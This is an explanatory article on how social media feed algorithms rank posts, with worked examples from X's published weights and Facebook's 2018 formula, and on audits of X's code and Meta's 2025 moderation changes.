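# Values in social media ranking algorithms, the power of platform design over users, and what both imply for AI systems

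## What does a feed algorithm do, and how can it hold values?

Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok are all built around a feed, a scrolling list of posts or videos that differs for each user. A feed algorithm, or ranking algorithm, is the software that chooses and orders the items in that list. It is a kind of recommender system, a system also used by shops and music services that predicts which items a person will respond to and shows those first. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks posts individually for more than 2 billion Facebook users.

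In the 2000s, people on Facebook and Twitter (now X) saw posts from the accounts they subscribed to and had no button for resharing them. Resharing came next and let posts spread from person to person. Ranking by prediction followed, and Twitter adopted it in 2016. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), treats subscription, resharing and prediction as three pure types that nearly every platform mixes. TikTok's main page comes close to pure prediction, since whom a user follows matters little there.

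### From a pool of posts to an ordered list

A feed algorithm builds a ranked feed in roughly four stages: gathering, predicting, scoring and filtering. Meta and X both describe their systems publicly. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, covers posts from a user's own connections. X (2026) describes its For You feed alongside the code. X released the code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May.

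In the gathering step, the platform selects candidate posts to rank. Facebook collects posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, leaves out those it has flagged for breaking its rules, and uses a lightweight model to cut the rest to about 500. X combines recent posts from accounts the user follows with posts by strangers that match the user's past activity. A post that isn't selected at this step cannot appear in the feed, even if it would have ranked highly later.

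Next, the system estimates how the user would react to each candidate. X's model predicts the probability of fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. Facebook uses more than a hundred prediction models. Such recorded reactions are commonly called engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behaviour that occurs in normal use of a platform and is thought to correlate with value to the user, the company or others. The system bases its predictions mostly on how similar users responded to similar posts in the past.

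Scoring turns the predictions into a single number. The system multiplies each probability by a ranking weight, a number that fixes how much that reaction counts, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights on X, so they lower a post's rank. Changing the weights can change the order of a feed even when the posts and predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a political jibe has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If both reactions have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.11 and the jibe 0.07, so the photo comes first. If the weight of a reply rises to 10, the photo scores 0.20 and the jibe 0.34, so the jibe comes first.

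X filters out posts at two stages. Before scoring, it drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from a blocked account or with a muted keyword. After picking the top posts, it removes deleted posts, spam and gore. To add variety, X also lowers the scores of posts by an author who keeps recurring, and Facebook avoids showing several videos in a row. Part of this work is moderation, which means deciding which content to remove, label, hide behind a warning or show to fewer people. Showing a post to fewer people without removing it is called demotion. Platforms can do this by lowering the post's rank, so moderation and ranking overlap.

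Many critics of ranking algorithms would prefer a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Such a feed uses no predictions or weights, but it still ranks posts by a rule, and the order matters because people do not read to the end. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Showing the newest posts first favors accounts that post often.

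*Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008), a book on how the presentation of options affects choice, makes the same point with Carolyn, an imaginary manager of school cafeterias. She learns that the order of the dishes changes what children eat, and she has to choose some order. Even a random order, which sounds fair, would leave children at some schools with worse diets than those at others. Orders can still differ in how good they are and how strongly they favor particular values. A chronological feed, for example, has the advantage that users can state its rule in a sentence and check that the platform follows it.

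### Three senses in which a feed has values

Stray and colleagues adopt a definition of a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Software doesn't consider anything important, so people who say that a feed algorithm has values may mean that its designers intended it to serve some value, that the objective it maximises implies one, or that the posts it ranks highest reflect one.

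After Facebook changed its formula in 2018, the feed's intended value, its objective and its output did not match. The company said it wanted to show more from friends and family and less from media and brands, so the intended value was something like closeness. The new objective, which it called "meaningful social interactions", was a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which reconstructs the formula from leaked documents, reports that a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, which implies that spread is what matters. Facebook found in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and by Narayanan's account outrage and division were gaining reach in the feed. He offers the reshare weight as a potential reason, not a proven cause.

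The second and third senses also apply when nobody intended to promote any particular value. X says it has removed every "hand-engineered feature" from its system and lets the model learn relevance from what users do, but people still had to choose which fifteen reactions to predict and how much weight to give each. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an apparently value-free objective like this favours content that excites or provokes, and with it short-term individual values such as enjoyment and novelty. *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), an essay from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), adds that even the surveys and other corrections platforms have added mostly concern individual users' experience, so the software cannot account for effects on society.

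Each sense requires different evidence. Intentions can be found in company statements and internal documents, objectives in code and weights, and output only in records of what people were shown. A company can describe its intentions honestly and still be wrong about what its feed shows people.

### Is a ranked feed a nudge?

Thaler and Sunstein also use the cafeteria to explain the term "nudge". They call anyone who organises the setting in which other people decide a "choice architect". A nudge is any aspect of that setting that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way" without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge. A cafeteria's ban on junk food and a platform's deletion of a post are hard limits, because they remove an option. Deception differs from both nudges and hard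 limits because it works by giving someone a false belief, as when a "close" button opens an advertisement.

This definition doesn't require a nudge to benefit anyone. Thaler and Sunstein recommend nudges that leave people better off "as judged by themselves", but that is their political programme, which they call libertarian paternalism. Carolyn would still be nudging if she arranged the dishes to maximise profit or to please the suppliers who pay the largest bribes.

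The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, extended the idea to software that works on large amounts of personal data. She compares a speed hump with the directions in Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything, but the hump is the same for everyone, including ambulances, while the map responds to a missed turn by working out a new route from the car's position and live traffic. A hypernudge is like the map, personalised and continually updated. The system changes what each person sees based on their behaviour, passes the data back to the choice architect for other uses, and adjusts again as trends appear across the whole population. It can also reach far more people at once, since a single change at Facebook can affect millions while a hump slows one or two cars at a time.

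Whether a personalised feed meets the original definition of a nudge determines how much of the usual reassurance about nudges ("you can always choose otherwise") applies to it. There is a decent case that it meets the definition. Ranking forbids nothing and charges nothing. Its effects are predictable, at least in aggregate. By Narayanan's figures, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, but the predictions are good across millions of users. Users can also avoid the ranking or adjust it. Facebook users can open a "Following" view that lists posts newest first and contains no recommendations, and they can hide posts or unfollow people. Few do so. Stanford HAI notes that very few users ever change a default, and Stray and colleagues report that many do not know the controls exist. But inertia alone does not disqualify a nudge, since Thaler and Sunstein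 built much of their theory on people's habit of staying with the default.

The better argument against this concerns what the user knows. Cafeteria customers can see the cake behind the fruit, but feed users never see the posts that missed the first cut, so they can hardly choose one over what is on the screen. Yeung says that people using search engines are "theoretically free" to look through hundreds of thousands of results but in practice visit the first page or two. Ignoring what the feed shows is also less of an escape than it looks, because it helps determine what the feed shows next. Meta predicts whether a user will scroll past a post, and one signal it uses is how often the user has recently scrolled past that friend's posts.

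Opening the app to the ranked view, with the chronological view a tap or two away, is a nudge by the 2008 definition. The ranking within that view technically meets the definition for posts a user could reach by scrolling, but the definition fits badly for the much larger number of posts that never became candidates. "Hypernudge" is a useful name for the ranking's influence, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the influence is easy to avoid.

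Yeung also argues that even an ordinary nudge is a form of deception if it deliberately exploits people's lapses of reasoning, because it bypasses their judgement. In many cases, that would erase the distinction between nudging and deceiving. This objection seems weaker for the fruit, which anyone can notice and resent, than for an order of posts that only one user sees and that soon changes.

### What people say and what they do

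The scoring stage depends on treating people's behaviour as a sign of what they want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, and those people report when asked stated preferences. The two can conflict. A person may say in a survey that she would like less political quarrelling in her feed, then stop at every quarrel she sees. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) treats revealed preferences as one of several things an AI system might be aligned with, alongside a person's instructions, intentions, ideal preferences, interests and values.

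Platforms rely heavily on users' behaviour, partly because they have so much data on it. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Surveys reach a very small fraction of users, and only as often as those users will tolerate. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched, rather than on thumbs up or survey answers, because the viewing history was orders of magnitude larger. Platforms can also observe behaviour immediately and for each post. A company ultimately cares about outcomes such as whether a user is still around next year, but it can't observe those in time to choose the next video. Its system therefore optimises engagement as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal. Engagement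 is also profitable, because engaged users come back and see advertisements.

People's behaviour is imperfect evidence of what they want. Stray and colleagues list cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations among the reasons it can misrepresent preferences. Time spent on a post is a common signal, but if older people read more slowly, it will overstate how satisfied they are. Quick reactions such as swipes and pauses are a particular problem because they are more likely to reflect impulse than considered judgement. People can linger over an angry video and later regret watching it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's algorithm wrongly treated outrage as a sign of interest.

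Ranking posts by what users choose is circular, because the ranking affects what they choose. In the cafeteria example, Carolyn can't follow the suggestion to give the children whatever they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on the order of the dishes. Similarly, people pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, so a click on the first post partly reflects its position. Engineers can try to correct for this, but they cannot observe what a user would have chosen if the posts had no order.

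Asking people what they want does not solve the problem by itself, because answers change with the wording of the question and respondents like to look good. Platforms still use surveys. Meta asks some Facebook users whether a post was "worth your time" and trains models to predict how everyone else would have answered. This extends a small number of answers to many users, but the predictions are still estimates from behaviour and can differ from what people would actually say.

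### Exposure, behaviour and harm

Arguments about feeds conflate three claims that need different evidence: that design changes what people see, that it changes what they do or think, and that it harms them. If a new ranking weight doubles the number of diet videos in a teenager's feed, she may scroll past them all, or she may start cooking and be better for it. The videos may also distress her without changing her habits, so harm doesn't require a change in behaviour.

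Exposure is the easiest to establish. Researchers can record real feeds, or run artificial accounts and log what the platform shows them, a method called a sock-puppet audit. As Stray and colleagues point out, an artificial account has no opinions to change, so this method provides no evidence of persuasion. To study persuasion, researchers need real people, preferably randomly assigned to different feeds, because otherwise they cannot separate the feed's effects from users' own choices about what to look for.

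Detecting harm requires measuring how people are faring and judging what counts as damage. Experiments can miss the damage when it is collective. A platform tests a change by comparing users who get it with users who do not, assuming that the change affects only the first group. Narayanan observes that if a feed degrades a country's politics, it does so for both groups and for people who have never opened the app, so the comparison may show no difference.

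## How does a ranking formula favour some posts over others?

Most companies keep their ranking weights confidential. X published its own on 13 August 2026, in the settings for its For You feed. Anyone can use them to work out, reaction by reaction, why one post ranks above another.

### The weights X published

X scores a post separately for each viewer by multiplying the predicted probability of each reaction by its weight and adding up the results. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, and 5 for replying to the post, quoting it or sending it by direct message. Copying the link, usually a step towards sharing the post outside X, has the largest positive weight of the familiar reactions, at 20. The negative weights are larger in magnitude, at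 −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which goes through the same code in detail, gives matching figures for likes, replies, copied links and reports. The list that Social Media Today relays from Business Insider also matches these figures after rounding.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports from the code that the weights also compensate for how often each reaction happens. People often like posts and seldom copy links, so a copied link needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Each weight therefore reflects both how much X values a reaction and how rare it is, so although a copied link has forty times the weight of a like, X doesn't necessarily value it forty times as much. Blocking someone is surely a stronger rejection than tapping "not interested", yet its weight is closer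 to zero.

The same ambiguity affects a dispute about replies, which critics blame for filling feeds with quarrels. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed to critics that the algorithm had once favoured replies but added "This is no longer true", according to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*. In the August code, a reply still had ten times the weight of a like. Whether this favours replies depends on how much rarer they are than likes.

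### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Soon after the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that a single report cancels out 468 likes. The claim spread widely enough that X's developers added an explanation to the code the next day.

The formula applies its weights to predictions about one particular viewer and doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. It multiplies −234 by the probability that the viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny. X says a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The report weight is 468 times the size of the like weight, so on average the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Without a large negative weight, the risk of a report would hardly affect the ranking.

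Actual reports can still have consequences because they become training data. Antipov relays X's explanation that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reacting. X also says it counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the person came across the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have less effect than one might expect from its size. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions, however, that coordinated reports might still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

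### A worked example

Suppose the system compares two posts for the same viewer. Post A is a pleasant update from an account that the viewer follows but that doesn't follow them back. Post B is a provocation. The table uses invented probabilities and X's weights.

| Reaction | Weight | Probability, post A | Contribution, post A | Probability, post B | Contribution, post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
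| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.118** | | **0.253** |

Post B easily outscores post A, although the viewer is a fifth as likely to like it and fifty times as likely to report it. Replies account for most of B's score. The risk of a report removes nearly a third of what the other reactions add. If nothing else changed, the chance that this viewer reports B would have to rise from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 930 for B's score to fall to A's.

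Cutting the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, with everything else unchanged, gives post A a score of 0.078 and post B a score of 0.013, so A comes first. Whoever sets the reply weight therefore decides which of the two posts this person sees first.

X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author. With the original weights, if the viewer does not follow B's author, B's score falls from 0.253 to 0.190, which is still higher than A's. The multiplier would have to be below about 0.47 for A to rank above B. But if A's author followed the viewer back, X would raise the reply weight for that post from 5 to 20, and A would score 0.268, ahead of B even without the discount.

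Real scores have many more terms. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions that the August code combines, whereas X's description in May listed fifteen reactions. The predictions include viewing time, which has a weight of 0.004 per predicted second.

### Adjustments after the sum

Several hand-set rules change a post's score after the system has added it up. The 0.75 discount also applies to replies and reposts by accounts the viewer follows, so only their original posts are exempt. When the system ranks several posts by one author, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Another rule can lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. If a post's negative reactions outweigh its positive ones, the system squeezes its score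 into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all posts with a better balance.

X introduced the higher reply weight for mutual follows in July 2026. "We noticed this data was missing from the algo," Bier said in a statement carried by Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). Without it, he said, friends appeared less often and the reply section felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". He also hoped the change would help groups form around shared interests.

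Bier wanted people to see more of their friends' posts, but the boost multiplies the predicted probability of a reply. It therefore adds almost nothing to the score of a friend's holiday photo that the viewer would enjoy without replying to, and far more to that of a friend's argument about parking.

### Facebook's change of 2018

In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions" to try to bring friends closer, and gave comments and emoji reactions far more weight than likes. The Wall Street Journal published the point values in September 2021, from documents that the former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen had copied. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment thirty. Facebook then scaled the points by the relationship between the two people, so a comment between strangers counted for less than one between friends.

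Facebook began valuing every emoji reaction at five likes in 2017, according to an October 2021 Washington Post investigation of the same documents. The anger emoji counted as much as the heart. One employee warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news.

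That finding is a correlation, and infuriating posts might have spread well under any formula. The documents also contain more direct evidence about the effect of the weights, from people who write posts for a living. European political parties told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had caused its posts to go from 50% to 80% negative. This is the party's own account, and parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone. Still, it describes an effect that the worked example leaves out, which is that authors learn over time what the formula favours and write more of it.

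In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of the anger emoji from five likes to four, and in 2020 it reduced all emoji reactions to one and a half. In September 2020 it set the weight of anger to zero and raised love and sadness to two likes each. Its data scientists then found that users were seeing less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. This is better evidence than the 2019 correlation because it concerns what happened when the weight changed. It is also evidence that a company can make such a change without losing engagement.

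In 2020 Facebook removed a boost for posts that its models expected to spread through long chains of resharing, but only for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo quoted by the Journal, Mark Zuckerberg would not extend the change to other subjects if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", the measure Facebook had designed as a stand-in for closeness. By then the company was protecting this measure even against staff who thought it was doing damage.

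### Does learning from users leave only their preferences?

X presents its removal of hand-engineered features as a way to avoid this kind of tinkering. A feature is a piece of information that a machine learning model receives as input. Twitter's 2023 system used hundreds of features designed by engineers. One was a reputation score from 0 to 100, computed from who follows whom. The computation gave verified accounts the maximum starting weight.

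People's choices still stand between users and their own preferences, as the August code shows. Besides the weights, people chose the 0.75 discount, the penalty for repeated authors and the help for small accounts. X's staff added the boost for mutual follows six months after the company first released the rewritten system. X's own statement is consistent with this. It is mainly about the model's inputs, and the full wording, quoted by helloai in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, adds only that "most heuristics" have gone too.

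A model trained on reactions can acquire a bias that nobody intended, so X's predictions may not accurately reflect what users like, even if its staff adjust only a few settings. The model learns from reactions to posts that an earlier version of the feed showed. If that version favoured some accounts, those accounts had more chances to win followers and replies, and the new model may learn to predict strong reactions to them. Removing the rule that favoured them would not remove what the model had learned from its effects. People who react often also supply more of the training data than people who read without reacting.

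X may favour posts from paying accounts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, traced how successive versions of X's published code treated these accounts. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts by subscribers with a blue checkmark by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers had been removed or were in code that no longer ran, but the ranking model still received the author's checkmark status as an input. The model could have learned to rank posts from authors with a checkmark higher, to rank them lower or to ignore the checkmark. helloai observes that outsiders cannot see whether the model in the 2026 system has learned to favour people who pay.

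A model may rank subscribers' posts higher because subscribers put more effort into them and readers enjoy them more. In that case, the model is predicting well rather than showing a slant. Bekavac and Mayer propose testing for a slant by giving the model pairs of posts that are identical except for the checkmark and comparing the scores. A difference in scores would still need interpretation, because readers may respond to the checkmark itself.

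The mutual-follow episode is stronger evidence that unintended slants occur, since it comes from the company. If Bier's account is right, strangers crowded out friends because the system lacked a piece of information, not because anyone decided they should, and a member of staff had to notice and correct the problem. If X had left the ranking to the existing inputs and training, without further rules, it would have kept a pattern that it considered a fault.

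Outsiders also cannot easily run the comparison test on the live model. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said of the ranker that "you can even run [it] yourself outside the company", as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov describes what X supplied for that purpose as synthetic data and scaled-down configurations. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the release, lists among the omissions the live model's trained parameters, the millions of numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. A small model trained on synthetic data can show that the system works, but it cannot reflect the habits of X's users or any slant in the record of them. Gregor Wiedemann, of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, was among the experts who judged the publication of X's code to be of limited value for a similar reason. The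 feed depends mostly on AI, and the data behind that AI is unclear, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*.

### What an audit of the code could establish

X has published ranking code in three different forms. The first came in March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called it "highly redacted" and incomplete. It did include weights, which counted a reply 27 times as much as a like, and 150 times as much if the post's author then engaged with the reply. The weights soon went out of date. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that the company had already updated the file once since the release.

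In September 2025 X added more than 65,000 lines to the same collection of code. The new code connected the feed to Grok, X's large language model, but X left out the working weights. The third version is a rewritten system that X released in a separate collection in January 2026. PPC Land reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to update it every four weeks. X did not release the weights until the August update.

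Bekavac and Mayer's November 2026 audit covers the 2025 code, not the rewritten system. Audits of source code are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms, which found only one that had inspected source code, and that one looked at news apps.

The 2025 collection has roughly 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in full. Bekavac and Mayer used X's public statements to list components worth checking, then started at the finished timeline and worked backwards. For each component, they first confirmed that the code producing the feed could reach it. They then traced each piece of information back until they either found its origin in the published code or reached something X had not released, which they call a dead end.

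They sorted the components into four tiers:

- **Fully inspectable.** Both the logic and its settings are public. The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours is an example.
- **Parameter-dependent.** The logic is public, but X can set the values elsewhere. The code had a default discount of 0.75 for unfollowed accounts, which the live system might have overridden.
- **Interface only.** An auditor can see the code call another system and receive an answer, but cannot see how that system reaches it. Grok's labels for posts work this way.
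- **Opaque.** Only a name is visible. X keeps a table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the pool of candidates, and the code gives no indication of how a post gets onto it.

A single post can pass through several tiers. Bekavac and Mayer followed a reply by a paying user on its way to someone who didn't follow that user. The age limit was fully inspectable. Settings outside the code controlled which of about 35 sources could supply the reply. An external model predicted fifteen reactions, and external weights combined them. The formula then multiplied the score by 0.75 because the reply came from an unfollowed account, and by 0.75 again because it was a reply. This left 0.5625 of the original score, unless X had changed the defaults.

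The audit found 13 places where code that the feed used relied on something missing from the release. The missing parts included both ranking models, the working values of 30 ranking weights, Grok's instructions and the definitions of its labels. All 30 weights were set to zero by default in the release, so anyone could see which reactions the system predicted, but not which ones it rewarded. The August 2026 weights show which reactions the rewritten system rewards, but they don't show this for the 2025 code, because X may have used different values with the older models.

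X's use of Grok makes its ranking harder to audit. The 2025 code could remove posts that Grok had labelled as spam or violent, and could pass Grok's judgements, such as "low quality" or "slop", to the ranking model. X published the rules for acting on the labels but not the criteria for assigning them. A researcher with access to an older kind of classifier could rerun it and get the same answer, but a language model may label the same post differently the second time. Bekavac and Mayer therefore argue that auditors will need the stored labels as well as the instructions given to the model.

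One label recorded whether a post leaned left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, X used the label only for measurement and it did not affect recommendations. Consistent with this, the audit found that no filter, model input or scoring rule in the release used it. However, if X switched the logging on, the code could record how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each identified viewer had received. The label does not prove that X ranks posts by politics, but it is a reason to ask X for its records.

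Bekavac and Mayer also nearly reported gaps that didn't exist. The release still contained parts of the 2023 system that the feed could no longer reach, and these referred to 36 settings that the 2025 code never defined. The settings included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and a switch that had helped verified authors reach strangers. If Bekavac and Mayer hadn't checked which code the feed could reach, all 36 would have looked like gaps, and a careless reader could have accused X of running rules it had abandoned.

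Reading published code cannot establish which settings the live system uses or how often a rule takes effect, and outsiders cannot confirm that the published version is the one running. Researchers who record what real or artificial accounts see can detect a skew in the output. Twitter's own staff, for example, found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Code can help researchers find out whether such a skew comes from the choice of candidate posts, the weights or a special rule. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request non-public data from very large platforms, and Bekavac and Mayer intend their list of dead ends partly as a guide to what they could request.

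Any such request would have to account for changes to the system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk said in October 2026 that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately. The article describes the effect on feeds as uncertain. Such a change could reorder millions of feeds even if the published weights stayed the same, because new models change the predictions that the weights multiply.

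## What editorial choices are made in moderation?

Moderation determines which posts a ranking formula can order. X's *Our range of enforcement options* describes what the company may do to posts that break its rules, and to some that don't. Other large platforms use similar tools, and each tool requires a separate decision.

| Tool | Effect on the post | Decision it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nobody can see it | Is it harmful enough to keep from everyone? |
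| Label | Everyone can see it, with added context | Is it misleading, and whose account of the facts should appear beside it? |
| Warning screen | Viewers have to click through to it | What would people want to be warned about? |
| Demotion | Fewer people see it | How much reach should it lose, and should the author know? |
| Exclusion from recommendation | Followers can see it, but strangers don't come across it | What may a platform show to people who didn't ask for it? |

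X puts adult content and graphic violence behind warning screens even where its rules allow them, so a warning screen doesn't necessarily mean the author broke a rule. X can also leave up a post that breaks its rules if it thinks the public has an interest in seeing it, but it then adds a notice and limits the post's reach. X's strictest limits confine a post to its author's profile, which is close to removal for anyone whose readers come from the feed. According to X's *California Terms of Service Report*, the company first limited reach only for hateful conduct and later did so for abuse, civic integrity and violent content.

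Users usually know when their posts are removed and can contest the removal, but demotion is harder to notice. In August 2026 X began testing a tool that shows some users the labels limiting their posts' visibility, Social Media Today reported. *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blog post by onyxdigital, describes a gap in the code released the same day. When X judges a reply to be spam, it can give the reply a ranking score of zero and attach a label. If the reply comes from a government account or one with a high reputation score, the code skips the label but can still record the zero, so the tool has no label to show the user. Only X knows how often this happens. The same code's check for coordinated spam ignores replies under posts by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, which saves computing for the threads most people see but leaves small accounts with less protection.

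*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. The filter changed how visible offensive content was but did not change users' behaviour.

### One post under two sets of rules

After X ranks a feed, a separate system allows each post, puts it behind a warning screen or drops it. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, found that the January 2026 code checks posts from accounts the viewer follows at one level, TimelineHome, and all other posts at a stricter level, TimelineHomeRecommendations. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks in the August code that don't apply if the viewer follows the author.

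Suppose a small shop posts a discount code and one of the stricter spam checks flags it by mistake. Ann follows the shop, so she still sees the post. Ben doesn't follow it, so X drops the post from his feed no matter how highly the formula ranked it for him.

The stricter checks include classifiers tuned for high recall, which catch as much spam as possible but wrongly flag more innocent posts. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 100,000 posts are spam. A cautious classifier might catch 600 of them and wrongly flag 100 innocent posts. A high-recall one might catch 950 and wrongly flag 2,000, so about two-thirds of the posts it flags would be innocent. X tolerates more of these errors in recommendations because Ben, unlike Ann, never asked for the shop's posts and won't miss them. This is sensible for readers, but the shop loses the chance to reach new customers. Asking its followers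 won't reveal the problem, because they can still see the post.

Governments also influence the stricter set. The August code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations and treats authors the user follows differently. The relevant statute is quoted above the filter.

### Meta's reversal of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta changed several of its policies. It ended the US programme in which outside fact-checkers rated posts, and stopped demoting posts they had rated false. As a replacement it announced Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. For less serious violations, it would mostly wait for someone to report a post rather than search for violations itself. It also rewrote its rules on hateful conduct and began returning political posts to recommendations after years of demoting them. Fact-checking continued outside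 the US. In June 2026 the news agency AFP was still checking posts for Meta in 26 languages, according to an AFP report in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

In *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, Schneider (2025) compared Meta's old and new rules. The new rules allow users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and to argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs. Meta removed its bans on comparing groups of people to filth, disease or criminals, and a ban on calls to expel certain groups. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta kept its bans on Holocaust denial and blackface but deleted a sentence saying that hate speech may promote violence offline.

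Meta gave two main reasons. The first was mistaken removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. The second was that the rules themselves were wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called its restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender "out of touch with mainstream discourse". He and his colleagues accused the fact-checkers of bias. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) summarises Meta's worry as the needless suppression of posts that many users would consider acceptable political commentary.

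These reasons call for different remedies. A company that removes too many posts by mistake doesn't need to change its rules. It can require more certainty before each removal, as Meta did. But a lower error rate cannot justify allowing insults that the company used to ban, because that is a decision about which speech is worth protecting and whom to protect from insults.

Critics focused on that decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that Meta still forbids calling people mentally ill on the basis of other protected characteristics, so the exception singles out gender and sexual orientation. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributed the wider retreat to fear of retribution from Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency, and to frustration with error rates. Both motives could have contributed,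 and the timing fits either.

The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, objected mainly to how Meta made the changes. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (April 2025) criticises Meta for announcing them "hastily" and for sharing nothing about any prior review of their effect on human rights. In the same batch of cases, a majority of the Board agreed with Meta that two videos confronting or criticising transgender people should stay up, since they concerned a public debate and were unlikely to incite imminent violence. The Board unanimously ordered Meta to take down three posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims during the 2024 riots in Britain. It tested both sets of posts for a link to likely harm, but its members still disagreed about the videos.

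### Measurements since the change

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the US by the end of March 2025. It was also removing less content, which reduces wrongful removals even if accuracy stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) later gave accuracy rates, classing more than 90% of Facebook removals and more than 87% of Instagram removals worldwide as correct. By mid-2026 the rates were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

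Those percentages leave out harmful posts that Meta failed to remove. Meta accounts for these by estimating prevalence, the share of all content views that go to violating content. Prevalence has risen most clearly for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
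| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

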